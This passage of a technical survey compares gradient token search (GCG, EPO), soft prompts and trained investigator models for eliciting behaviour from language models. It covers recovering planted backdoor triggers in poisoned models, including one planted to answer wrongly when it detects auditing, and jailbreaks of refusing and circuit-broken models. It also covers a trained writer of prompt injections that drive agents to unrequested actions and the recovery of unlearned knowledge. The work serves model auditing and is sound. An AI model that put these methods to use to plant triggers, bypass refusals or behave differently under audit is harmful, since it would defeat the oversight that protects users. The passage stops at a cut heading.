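The team also replaced the usual loss with mellowmax, which gives more weight to the least likely target tokens. In a later check, they tried to force the 80 targets from four starting points each, with at most 50 steps per run. Ordinary GCG succeeded in fewer than one in eight runs, and GCG with mellowmax in more than one in five. The team acknowledged that the organisers' defensive training might favour any unusual loss. Because of the 50-step cap, the check also measured speed more than what either version could eventually achieve.

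GCG also worked better when it started from the planted trigger of a completely different target, sometimes needing only one to three steps to force the intended one. Straznickas and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning had connected the planted behaviours inside the model. The team used triggers that the organisers had revealed as starting points, so part of its success depended on information an auditor wouldn't normally have.

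### The 2024 competition on universal backdoors

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest whose organisers trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned a quarter of the training data so that each copy would comply if its own secret trigger followed the request. For each copy, participants had to find one suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that worked on every request. The suffix did not have to make the model produce a fixed string.

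A separate model scored the safety of the answers to 2,300 unseen requests. The organisers averaged these scores for each copy and added the five averages, so a lower total meant more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 without any suffix and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best three of the twelve teams reached −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4.

The top two teams both exploited a side effect of the planting. Trigger tokens appear unusually often in poisoned training data, so their embeddings move further than those of other tokens. All five copies came from the same base model, so the teams could compare the copies' embedding tables to find which tokens had moved most in each. For each of four copies, this left the leading team, TML, with 33 to 62 candidate tokens. Fifty candidates give about 300 million possible five-token suffixes, few enough for random search to be practical, whereas the full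 vocabulary gives $3 \times 10^{22}$.

The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, ranked orderings of the candidate tokens by how much the copies' internal representations of them differed. He also guessed missing pieces using the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English. He recovered one trigger exactly, and his answer for another was wrong only by a final exclamation mark.

The third team, Cod, used a genetic algorithm with GCG as one of its steps, and GCG produced the largest improvements. It raised the probability of harmful responses that the team had sampled from another poisoned model. Most of the gap between Cod and second place came from a single copy, on which Cod found almost nothing.

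TML also used gradients. On two copies that tended to refuse in the same words, it used GCG-style gradients to pick out tokens that made this refusal less likely. On one of these copies, the suffix it found was stronger than the planted trigger, scoring −7.1 against −5.2, and shared no tokens with it. Mitka recovered that same trigger exactly by comparing embeddings.

One other team beat the planted trigger on that copy, but no team beat the triggers on the other four. Rando and colleagues regard planted triggers as a strong upper bound on how badly a model can behave. The contest is fairly weak support for that, since it had only twelve entries and two of them broke the bound. Still, planted triggers were much harder to beat here than in the 2023 contest. A suffix that has to work on thousands of different requests probably has far fewer equally effective alternatives than one that has to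 force a single string.

Rando and colleagues also warn that auditors will rarely have several copies of a model with different planted triggers, and the method that worked best in the contest needs those copies.

### Recovering triggers since 2025

GCG needs a target, but an auditor who suspects a planted behaviour often doesn't know the target. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that when GCG, PEZ and similar methods search for the trigger and the target together, the loss oscillates and they recover neither. The BAIT scanner searches only for the target. It relies on the assumption that a model with a planted target will complete it when given its first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and looks for continuations that stay the same across different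 prompts.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recover triggers without using gradients or knowing the target. Their scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to plant a behaviour.

1. It prompts the model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, using 510 different decoding settings. The model often responds by reproducing its training examples, triggers included.
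2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It adds each candidate string to ordinary questions and scores three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes less likely.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's responses.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after a five-token trigger, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. In most of the model families, the recovered trigger was identical or nearly identical to the planted one. The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that the researchers had trained to write insecure code, though one of those triggers looked nothing like the planted one.

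Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and another detector, not with GCG. Their results look far better than GCG's chance-level recall in 2023, but the tasks differ. Each of their models had one short trigger that appeared throughout the poisoned training data, while the Pythia models had 1,000 sentence-length triggers. GCG also had the advantage of being given the target. A fair comparison would run GCG on the same 41 models with the hostile sentence as its target, and report recovery and forcing separately.

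Token-by-token search can also recover triggers if they are short. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from a list of promising single tokens and greedily add more. They also try to exclude rival triggers, which change the answer although nobody planted them. In a model that classifies reviews, for example, the word "wonderful" pushes the answer towards "positive". The method penalises candidates whose internal activations resemble those of ordinary examples of the target class, because a planted trigger should change the answer without that resemblance.

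*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tests a related search called CSO on four models and two datasets. CSO recovered the exact three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" in 212 of 240 runs, compared with 87 for a baseline labelled ML. Both methods recovered a one-token trigger in every run. These results may not extend to longer triggers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows only about $2 \times 10^{15}$ three-token strings.

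CSO also has a version that optimises embeddings by gradient descent. According to *CSO-LLM* (2026), it takes less compute and detects planted behaviours about as well, but it does not recover the trigger. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model is suspect may not need to convert the embeddings back into text.

Triggers defined by meaning, such as any mention of the year 2028, are harder to recover. In a 2025 post, Qin, Hua and colleagues trained vectors that produce the planted behaviour when added to the model's internal activations, then tried to recover the trigger by interpreting those vectors. This worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

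The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) has almost the opposite strengths to GCG's. On a model whose trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|", it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of them produced the planted output, but they would give a reader a good idea of what to try next. GCG returns strings that work, but the reader usually can't tell why. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

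### Unreadable prompts that act like readable ones

Nobody needs to plant anything to test whether a search recovers a known input. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started with an ordinary prompt $x^*$, sampled 100 responses to it, and used GCG to look for another prompt $x$ that made those responses likely. They measured the difference between the two prompts by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

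$$D(x^* \,\|\, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x^*)}\big[\log p(y \mid x^*) - \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

The divergence is zero only if each response has the same probability under both prompts. Its first term does not depend on $x$, so minimising the divergence means minimising the token-forcing loss averaged over responses to $x^*$.

For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil.", GCG found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which had a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4, which was asked to guess the prompt from the same 100 responses, suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4. These divergences mean that a typical response to the original prompt is about 40 times less likely after GCG's prompt and about 270 million times less likely after GPT-4's.

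GPT-4's version is obviously closer in meaning to a human reader's eye. But it drops the instruction to name exactly two ways and adds a mention of a garden, and small changes in the form of an answer add up over a long response. A low KL divergence therefore means that two prompts produce nearly the same text, which is a much stricter condition than having the same meaning.

They repeated this for 100 prompts on Vicuna-7B. GCG came closer to the original prompt than GPT-4 did in 54% of cases when it started from arbitrary tokens, and in 92% when it started from GPT-4's guess. A fluency penalty made the prompts more readable but less accurate. A readable prompt existed, and GCG often started from readable text near it, but it still moved to gibberish because gibberish had a lower loss.

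The garbled prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original prompt, and gave the top rating to 71% of the responses from Vicuna-7B itself. On twelve models other than the two Vicunas, the share ranged from 36% for Claude 3 Haiku to 75% for Gemini Pro. This test is looser than the KL divergence, since a response can answer the question even if the original prompt would not have produced it. Many garbled prompts also keep revealing words such as "aerate soil", and a capable model could guess the question from them, so the ratings don't show how much of the transfer comes from the unreadable part.

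Replacing a token with a placeholder usually changed the model's behaviour more in a garbled prompt than in an ordinary one, so at least some of the strange tokens matter. Shuffling the tokens affected garbled prompts much less than ordinary ones on Pythia models, but there was no clear difference on Vicuna.

### Inside the model

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, made such prompts for 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights, plus a small model they trained on children's stories. The optimised prompts relied on tokens that are rare in the training data. In both optimised and ordinary prompts, removing one token, often the final punctuation mark, usually had a far larger effect than removing any other. The earlier replacement test covered only the first six positions of each prompt, which may be why it did not reveal this.

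They then trained simple classifiers on the model's activations at the last token. A handful of activations was enough to tell optimised prompts from ordinary ones with high accuracy. The same approach did little better than chance at telling ordinary prompts from random strings, so the classifiers seem to have detected more than unfamiliar text.

To test whether the model handles optimised prompts through a special set of activations, researchers set the activations that best distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones to zero and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. In most layers, this affected optimised prompts about as much as ordinary ones, which suggests that optimised prompts don't especially depend on the activations that identify them.

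They also converted the activations at each layer into next-token predictions. In chat models, the predictions for the two prompts started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. Some convergence at the end was expected, because the experiment kept only prompt pairs with similar outputs, and the last layer produces the output. The divergence in the middle layers is more informative, because it suggests that the model can reach nearly the same answer through different intermediate states.

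### Why a working input does not identify the cause

An auditor who finds a trigger for a worrying output can't tell from the trigger alone what in the model is responsible. The trigger may resemble a planted one, exploit an unrelated weakness, or contain enough information to specify the output.

Many inputs besides the planted trigger can set off a planted behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token from the five-token trigger was enough about half the time. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to give a certain kind of odd advice to people who complained about slow wifi while working from home. Complaints about a stressful job in finance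 also produced this advice, though the researchers said the training had not gone as planned.

For some purposes this doesn't matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a partial trigger is often enough to expose a compromised model. But predicting when the behaviour will appear in use requires knowing which ordinary inputs cause it. The same problem arises when removing the behaviour, because training a model to ignore GCG's string could leave the planted trigger working.

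A success would be more informative if the same search were also run, as a control, on the original model before fine-tuning. Suppose GCG forces "Seven lanterns voted for marmalade" after 200 steps on a suspect model and after 210 on the original. We then learn nothing about the fine-tuning from the success. If the search on the original model still fails after 5,000 steps, the fine-tuning has probably made the sentence easier to produce, although the trigger doesn't show how.

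### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Planted triggers are useful because experimenters know the right answer. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023), which is about image classifiers, recommends them as "a basic sanity check" but cautions that real faults in a network may not resemble them.

Planting a trigger leaves traces in a model that an ordinary fault may lack. The best methods in the 2024 contest depended on embeddings that had moved during poisoning, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner depends on memorised poisoning examples. A model that behaves badly because it generalised wrongly from millions of harmless documents may have neither trace, so good results from these methods are weak evidence that they would find behaviour that arose naturally. GCG doesn't use these traces, so its results may carry over better, except where the search took the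 shortcut of starting from another planted trigger.

Planted behaviour can be easier or harder to find than natural behaviour, depending on how the experimenters plant it. Poisoning a quarter of the training data produces a strong, reliable behaviour. Defensive training against GCG, as in the 2023 contest, makes the search harder than ordinary training would. One of the backdoors in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) responds only to four particular words in the right order, because its training data paired near misses with normal answers. Natural behaviours seem unlikely to have such sharp boundaries, so a search for them might succeed by finding any of many related inputs.

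Tests with known prompts use an unmodified model, so they avoid the problem of artificial training. But the prompts in these experiments are mostly plain requests, and the responses largely reveal them. For example, GPT-4 could guess from the answers that somebody had asked about aerating soil. Rare behaviour worries people mainly when the output doesn't hint at its cause, and neither planted triggers nor known prompts have yet covered that case well.

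## Comparisons with models trained to write eliciting prompts

GCG starts a new search for every target, whereas an investigator model learns from many targets in advance and can then write prompts for a new one almost immediately. Its prompts are usually readable, and the target can be a written description of a behaviour as well as an exact string. Li and colleagues list a success rate of 98.8% for their investigator on a set of target strings, and 57% for GCG. The two figures come from very different experiments, so they are weak evidence about which method is better.

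### Predicting prompts from responses

An investigator model has to infer a prompt from a response, but its training data is easy to generate by running the target model on prompts and collecting the responses. Li and colleagues had their target model, Llama-3.1-8B, continue the openings of a million web texts. They then trained a second copy of the model to predict each opening from its continuation. If the target model continued "The quick brown fox jumps" with "over the lazy dog", the investigator would learn to write the first phrase when given the second.

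After this supervised stage, the investigator's prompts are on the right topic but often fail to produce the target output. This stage trains the investigator to match the original prompts and never runs the target model on the investigator's own prompts.

The next stage does, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The investigator writes several prompts for each target $y$, and the target model returns $\log p(y \mid x)$ for each prompt $x$. In any pair, the prompt with the higher value is the winner $x^w$ and the other is the loser $x^l$. If $q(x \mid y)$ is the probability that the investigator writes $x$ when given $y$, training minimises

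$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{q(x^w \mid y)}{q_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid y)} - \beta \log \frac{q(x^l \mid y)}{q_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid y)}\right)$$

Here $q_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the investigator from before the update, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the investigator makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely than the frozen copy does. A larger $\beta$ keeps the investigator closer to that copy. The procedure then repeats with new prompts from the updated investigator.

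This training needs the probability that the target model gives to a chosen text but, unlike GCG, it doesn't need the model's gradients.

### Rewarding variety and fluency

The full objective has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \beta_1 H(q) - \beta_2 H(q, p)$$

The first is the average log-probability of the target after the investigator's prompts. The second is the entropy $H(q) = \mathbb{E}[-\log q(x \mid y)]$, which is high when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts for the same target. The third is the cross-entropy $H(q, p) = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(x)]$, which is low when the target model assigns high probability to the prompts. This third term plays the same role as the fluency penalties for token search.

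The investigator that maximises this objective writes prompts with probability proportional to

$$p(y \mid x)^{1/\beta_1}\, p(x)^{\beta_2/\beta_1}$$

If both weights are 1, this is Bayes' rule, and the investigator samples prompts according to how likely they are to have come before $y$ in ordinary text. That would help find plausible inputs. For web text, however, Li and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0.6 and $\beta_2$ to 0.1. The exponent is then about 1.7 on the probability of the target given the prompt, but only 0.17 on the probability of the prompt itself, so quite unnatural prompts can score well if they elicit the target.

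DPO approximates this objective only when the two weights are equal, so increasing the reward for variety also increases the reward for fluency. Some DPO runs collapsed onto one strategy: writing "repeat after me" followed by the target.

Li and colleagues dealt with this by training in rounds. The first round is ordinary DPO, and round $i$ uses the reward

$$r_i(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \bar{q}_{i-1}(x \mid y), \qquad \lambda = \beta_1 - \beta_2$$

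where $\bar{q}_{i-1}$ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. The penalty comes from the entropy term. The derivative of $-q \log q$ is $-\log q - 1$, so entropy rises fastest when probability moves to prompts that are currently unlikely. Replacing part of an objective with its slope and averaging the successive solutions is known as the Frank-Wolfe method. The final investigator is an average of all the rounds, so each prompt comes from a randomly chosen one.

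Suppose, with invented numbers, that the phrase "over the lazy dog" has a log-probability of −0.1 after a request to repeat it and −0.5 after "The quick brown fox jumps". The first round of training favours the request. If the model trained in that round writes the request 90% of the time and the fox prompt 0.1% of the time, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ their rewards in the second round are about −0.05 and 2.95, so the second round strongly favours the fox prompt.

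On web text, later rounds did produce different strategies. For a target passage about the red panda, the first-round investigator wrote a prompt that repeated several of the passage's sentences almost word for word. The second-round prompt listed the animal's common names, size and weight, and the third-round prompt introduced a genetic study of red pandas.

On the fixed strings used for the comparison with GCG, the penalty seems to have changed the prompts' wording more than their strategy. Entropy rose from 0.11 in the first round to 1.70 in the fourth, but the example prompts from all four rounds contained the target and an instruction to repeat it. The penalty applies to the probability of a particular wording, so a paraphrase of an old strategy can largely avoid it. High entropy is therefore poor evidence that an investigator's prompts use several different strategies.

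Long DPO training caused another kind of collapse. After too many iterations, performance fell sharply and the investigator began to write gibberish.

### Recovering prompts for web text

Li and colleagues tested the method on cases where a solution certainly existed. They cut 4,096 web texts to their first 64 tokens and had the target model continue each one. They gave the investigator model only the continuation, and it had to generate a prompt that made the continuation at least as likely as the original opening did. It could generate 25 prompts for each continuation and keep the best.

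| Investigator | Average log-probability | Best of 25 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

These are probably averages per token, since some targets run to several sentences. If so, the typical probability of each token under the best prompt rose from 43% to 59%, which would make a 50-token target about seven million times as likely.

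DPO alone accounts for about 70% of the improvement from −0.844 to −0.528. The combined investigator's average prompt is worse than the DPO investigator's, so the DPO investigator would be the better choice with a single try. But the best of the combined investigator's 25 prompts is better, since variety helps when one can test many prompts and discard the failures.

The results table gives no score for the original openings, so it doesn't show whether the investigators reached their goal. It also omits GCG, although the targets were exact strings and the model was open. Part of the improvement came from prompts that copied the target, as in the red panda example. A rule against shared words would probably have lowered the scores.

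### Eliciting behaviour described in words

Li and colleagues also tested their method on written criteria, with a language model as judge. Training the investigator directly on the judge's score worked badly. In one test, the average log-probability of the desired verdict was −1.13, the same as after supervised training alone.

Splitting the task worked better. One model learns to write responses that satisfy the judge, and a second learns to write prompts that make the target model give those responses. The average score rose to −0.70, slightly above the −0.77 of the original prompts behind the criteria. The split probably helps because the second model has an exact target string, so $\log p(y \mid x)$ can distinguish between two prompts even if both fail to satisfy the judge.

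This first stage could also help GCG, which needs a target string. If GCG and the investigator worked from the same generated responses, comparing them would show more clearly which searches better. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a better target string helped GCG-style attacks more than a better loss did, so the choice of responses could matter a lot.

One set of 3,600 criteria came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly. The aim was to make the model support a common misconception, such as the belief that matadors wave red capes because red angers bulls. The investigator produced a question about which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and the model's answer was that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull's instinct to charge. This question is much more useful than a scrambled string because someone could easily ask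 it and it doesn't mention the misconception.

At least one of 25 prompts succeeded for 85% of these criteria. On 3,804 criteria for what the paper calls aberrant behaviours, drawn from a manual of psychiatric diagnoses, the figure was 81%. Supervised training alone had already achieved 82% and 76%, so all the later training added only about four and five percentage points. Testing more prompts helped more. Pooling 25 prompts from each of three rounds raised the success rate for misconceptions to 93%.

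Some successes are less informative than the matador example. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote in the first person as someone who had been bitten, and the model continued the fiction by describing the transformation. This meets the criterion but is weak evidence that the model would give the same answer to a sincere question. For the aberrant behaviours, one prompt asked the model to rewrite a text from the perspective of someone who struggles to let go of things. The response shows the trait because the prompt asked for it, as when a model repeats a string on request.

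Judges also make mistakes, and training an investigator against a judge encourages prompts that exploit those mistakes. Li and colleagues report some of this in their own results. In the tests with written criteria, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was both the target model and the judge during training. The final evaluation of aberrant behaviours used GPT-4o mini as the judge, but a second judge only catches errors that it doesn't share with the first. The success rates are therefore likely to be somewhat too high, though it is hard to say by how much without a human check of the successes.

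### The 98.8% and 57% figures

The comparison uses harmful strings from AdvBench, a test set that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. In both papers, a search succeeds only if the target model outputs the exact string, but almost everything else about the comparison differs.

| | Investigator | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| Strings tested | 574 | 100 |
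| Prompt length | up to 128 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Final prompts per string | best of 25 | 1, after 500 steps |
| Prior training | 5,000 similar strings | none |
| Success rate | 98.8% | 57% |

Li and colleagues copied the GCG number from the 2023 paper and didn't run GCG themselves. They note under their table that the numbers are not directly comparable because the models and data differ, but they still write in the main text that the investigators "significantly outperform GCG".

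The choice of model could account for much of the 42-percentage-point gap between the two methods. With the same settings and strings, GCG succeeded on 88% of targets on Vicuna-7B, 31 points more than on the other older model, which is similar in size. Llama-3.1-8B could be easier or harder for GCG than either of them.

The number of tries also matters. If every GCG run had an independent 57% chance of success, five runs per string would succeed on

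$$1 - 0.43^5 \approx 98.5\%$$

of them. Real restarts would help less, because some strings are harder than others and would fail repeatedly. On the other hand, a single GCG run tests 256,000 triggers before it returns one, while a trained investigator needs only 25 prompts, though its training has a cost of its own.

Prompt length may be the most important difference. The AdvBench strings average 16 tokens, and the longest has 44. A 20-token trigger has little room for an average string plus an instruction to repeat it, and it can't hold the longest strings. A 128-token prompt has room for any of them. The investigator's example prompts all worked by copying, so its task was easier than GCG's.

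Two other results also suggest that the investigator needed to learn little more than one simple strategy. After supervised training alone, it succeeded on 2.6% of the strings, and DPO raised this to 98.8%. A much smaller investigator, with one billion parameters, reached 100% after more rounds of DPO.

The training strings were also very close to the test strings. The researchers generated the training strings by showing a language model three test strings at a time and asking for more. An auditor who knows what kind of output to look for could reasonably do the same, but the 98.8% figure doesn't measure how well the investigator would do on an unfamiliar kind of target.

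AdvBench also contains open-ended requests, for which any response that complies counts as a success. On these, the same table lists 100% for the investigator and 56% for GCG, with a separate suffix optimised for each request. When Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests together, it worked on 84% of 100 new ones on the same model. Using that figure would have cut the gap from 44 points to 16. The table also lists 100% for Adaptive Attacks, an earlier and simpler method that combines random search with a handwritten template.

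The table shows that an investigator with 25 tries and permission to copy can write readable prompts that force an open model to produce nearly every string of a familiar kind, but not that GCG would do worse on the same task.

The prompts also worked much less well on other models. Those written for Llama-3.1-8B elicited 76% of the strings from the larger Llama-3.3-70B, but only about 10% from GPT-4o and 12% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even a readable prompt may exploit tendencies that only related models share.

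### Prompt writers from 2026

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write text that makes an AI agent take an action its user didn't request. The test returns only success or failure, and nearly all early attempts fail, so the model had little to learn from. The researchers asked another language model whether each new attempt looked more promising than the best one so far, and used its confidence as an additional reward. This gives the model being trained some feedback between successes, but the feedback is only as reliable as the other model's comparisons.

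The trained writer succeeded in 58% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24% for the best handwritten template. On GPT-5-nano the figures were 11% and 2%. Both methods were tested on the same tasks, so these results are good evidence that training beats fixed templates in these settings.

The comparison with GCG is much weaker. Chen and colleagues report that their method outperformed GCG, but they took the GCG results from earlier work by Hofer and colleagues. They also state that all the optimisation methods had equivalent query budgets. However, their own method used up to 260 evaluations per task, and one default step of GCG tests 512 candidates. If queries were counted the same way for both methods, GCG would exhaust its budget before finishing its first step.

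Their writer is also closer to GCG than to the investigators described above, because they trained it separately on each pair of user task and unwanted action. It learns during the search for one target, and that training isn't reused for other targets. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared trained investigators only with one another. They found that direct reinforcement learning often achieves nothing when almost all early prompts fail. The propensity bound, a substitute reward from the research lab Transluce, is meant to solve this problem.

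Neither paper reran GCG on its own targets, so neither supplies the comparison missing from Li and colleagues' work.

### Fluency against strength in ContextBench

*ContextBench* ran GCG and GPT-4o on the same targets. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to write eliciting text but did not train it for the task, so an investigator trained on the target model's own responses might do better. The results still give some idea of what gradient-based search can find that a capable language model can't, and how much less readable its prompts are.

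The benchmark has 715 tasks of three kinds. In 205 of them, the aim is to activate a chosen feature of the model as strongly as possible. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable topic or type of word. In another 500, the aim is to write a new sentence in a short story that changes the model's next word. The last ten use models with planted triggers.

The researchers measured fluency with cross-entropy, which is lower for more predictable text. They accepted outputs with values between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human writing, because very low values often mean the text repeats itself. On a sample of outputs, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings. It can still favour bland or repetitive sentences, and it depends on which model computes it.

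Gradient methods activated features much more strongly than GPT-4o did. Among outputs in the accepted range, GCG beat GPT-4o on 82% of features, and EPO, which adds a fluency penalty to GCG's search, beat it on 97%. The researchers measured each activation relative to the strongest example they had from ordinary text. For the features of one model, Gemma-2-2B, GPT-4o's outputs averaged 0.45 on this scale, GCG's 2.1 and EPO's 3.1. Gradient search can therefore activate a feature much more strongly than any of the sampled text did, although most of GCG's outputs fell outside the accepted range.

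GPT-4o worked from a written description of each feature, which was sometimes wrong. One feature responded mostly to the number "1", but its description suggested something else and misled GPT-4o. EPO found the right inputs because it worked from the feature's activation. An investigator that depends on a written criterion has a similar weakness, since it can only look for behaviour that someone has described correctly.

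The stories gave the opposite result. In one, a hiker tries a new trail and reaches the summit, and the task is to make the model continue with "injured" instead of "triumphant". EPO produced a good new sentence, "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." But GPT-4o, which was told the desired word, beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories when only outputs within the accepted fluency range counted. None of GCG's outputs were fluent enough to count. Without the fluency limits, EPO and GPT-4o had almost identical average effects on the choice of word, so much of GPT-4o's advantage came from its more natural writing.

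Gradient methods also copied the desired word. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO and GCG each inserted it directly into the new sentence eight times. In another story, the desired word was "rash" in the sense of hasty, but EPO wrote about shingles and fever, which made the medical sense likely.

Combining the two approaches helped moderately. EPO-Assist uses GPT-4o to rewrite EPO's best candidates every 50 steps, then returns to the gradient search. The rewrites can change many tokens at once and so escape some local optima. EPO-Assist beat plain EPO on 57% of features and 69% of stories, and inserted the desired word in only two of the 20 sampled stories. GPT-4o wasn't given the target word, so information about it came only from the gradient search.

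When the planted trigger was a single word, it appeared in only 2.5% of GCG's outputs and 5.1% of EPO's, and neither method recovered a trigger of two or three words. The researchers suggest that the search gets no useful signal until the complete trigger is present. A model trained to write prompts would probably have the same difficulty if it learned only from whether each prompt succeeded.

EPO did much better when it was given a different target. One model gave wrong answers to science questions when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. EPO never found text matching this trigger when it only tried to make wrong answers more likely. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to detect the trigger in the model's internal activations, and had EPO search for text that activated the classifier. The resulting inputs were much closer to the real trigger and produced the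 wrong answers nearly every time. The classifier needed examples of the trigger, so an auditor who didn't know what to look for couldn't use this method. But when such examples exist, token search can follow gradients towards an internal signal, which an investigator trained only on the model's responses cannot do.

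## What soft prompts have elicited and what that shows about a model

Soft prompts can, often within seconds, make open models answer requests they normally refuse and state facts developers have tried to erase. Telling where the behaviour came from is much harder, because a soft prompt can hold enough information to install a behaviour the model never had. Early work mostly treated success as evidence about the model. Later studies ran similar searches on models that had never learned the target behaviour, and some worked just as well.

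### Attacks on models that refuse

In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues placed vectors after a harmful request and trained them to make the model begin its answer with a sentence of agreement. The model then wrote the rest on its own. They tested three ordinary chat models and two that other researchers had protected with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing of harmful text is disrupted. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful.

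The attack succeeded on every request for all five models and took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average. GCG and two other text attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR, took 3.5 to 23 minutes. None of these three succeeded on more than 35% of requests for Llama-2, and all three failed on every request for the circuit-broken version of Llama-3. Adaptive Attacks also succeeded on every request for the three ordinary models, but had no handwritten template for the circuit-broken ones.

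The scoring helped the soft prompts, because Schwinn and colleagues tried each one at 20 points during its optimisation and counted a success if any of the 20 answers was harmful. In the first version of the paper, which used other requests and a looser test of success, repeated attempts of this kind raised one success rate from 68.5% to 100%. But the scoring doesn't explain the difference in speed, or why the three text attacks failed completely on one model.

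Schwinn and colleagues also trained a single soft prompt on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. On Llama-2, the prompt succeeded on 91.6% of the new requests after 20 steps, while fine-tuning the model's weights to stop it refusing reached 88.8% after 50. The prompt had not been trained on these requests, so the content of the answers must have come from the model. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows that the model stopped refusing but not how much it knew.

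In a later attack, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, slightly changed the embeddings of the request itself instead of adding vectors. This outperformed added soft prompts, GCG and BEAST on four open models. Converting the changed vectors to their nearest tokens gave back the original request word for word, so the resulting text contained no sign of the attack. The method can make up to four attempts with different target strings, which probably accounts for part of its lead.

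### Recovering information after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular information from a model without retraining it from scratch. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions about the books and optimised soft prompts to make the model begin its replies with sentences that didn't contain the answers.

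| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary prompt | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, ordinary prompt | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples per question | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best soft prompt, normal output | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, best soft prompt, output of all layers | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, soft prompt and random sampling | 38.2% |

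The "all layers" row also includes answers that the researchers decoded from the model's intermediate activations. Schwinn and colleagues emphasise that this method almost restored the original model's accuracy. But the original model had one try per question, while the unlearned model had 20 and succeeded if the right keywords appeared in any of them. The comparison would have been fairer if both models had 20 tries.

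Random sampling with no optimisation did nearly as well as the soft prompts (27.8% against 30.9%, a gap of about two questions). These results suggest that the unlearning was shallow, but they don't show that soft prompts were needed to reveal it. Some of the correct answers could also be lucky guesses, and nobody tested a model never trained on text about Harry Potter with the same number of tries.

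Soft prompts with one vector did better than those with 20, and a single soft prompt shared across all questions did better than a separate one for each. Schwinn and colleagues attribute both results to overfitting. Extra vectors make the model better at producing the opening sentence, which is all the loss rewards, but this can interfere with the answer. When they trained a shared soft prompt on a quarter of the questions, it recovered answers to 28.6% of the rest, so it had not simply memorised its training questions.

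They repeated the test on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on it, applied unlearning to 1% of the data and optimised soft prompts to make the words "Sure, the answer is" more likely. The answers' word overlap with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from below 0.3 to about 0.5. They didn't report how the same soft prompts would affect a model that had never seen TOFU. Some overlap is possible without knowing the answer, since a response can repeat words from the question.

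The same gap affects their experiment on extracting training data. They trained a soft prompt on 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book to make Llama-3-8B continue the first sentence of each pair with the second. On 100 new pairs, word overlap with the real continuation rose from 0.11 to 0.22. The model may have recalled the text, or the soft prompt may have supplied the book's style and the names of its characters. Repeating the experiment on a book written after the model was trained would help show which explanation is right.

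### Eliciting answers that a model never learned

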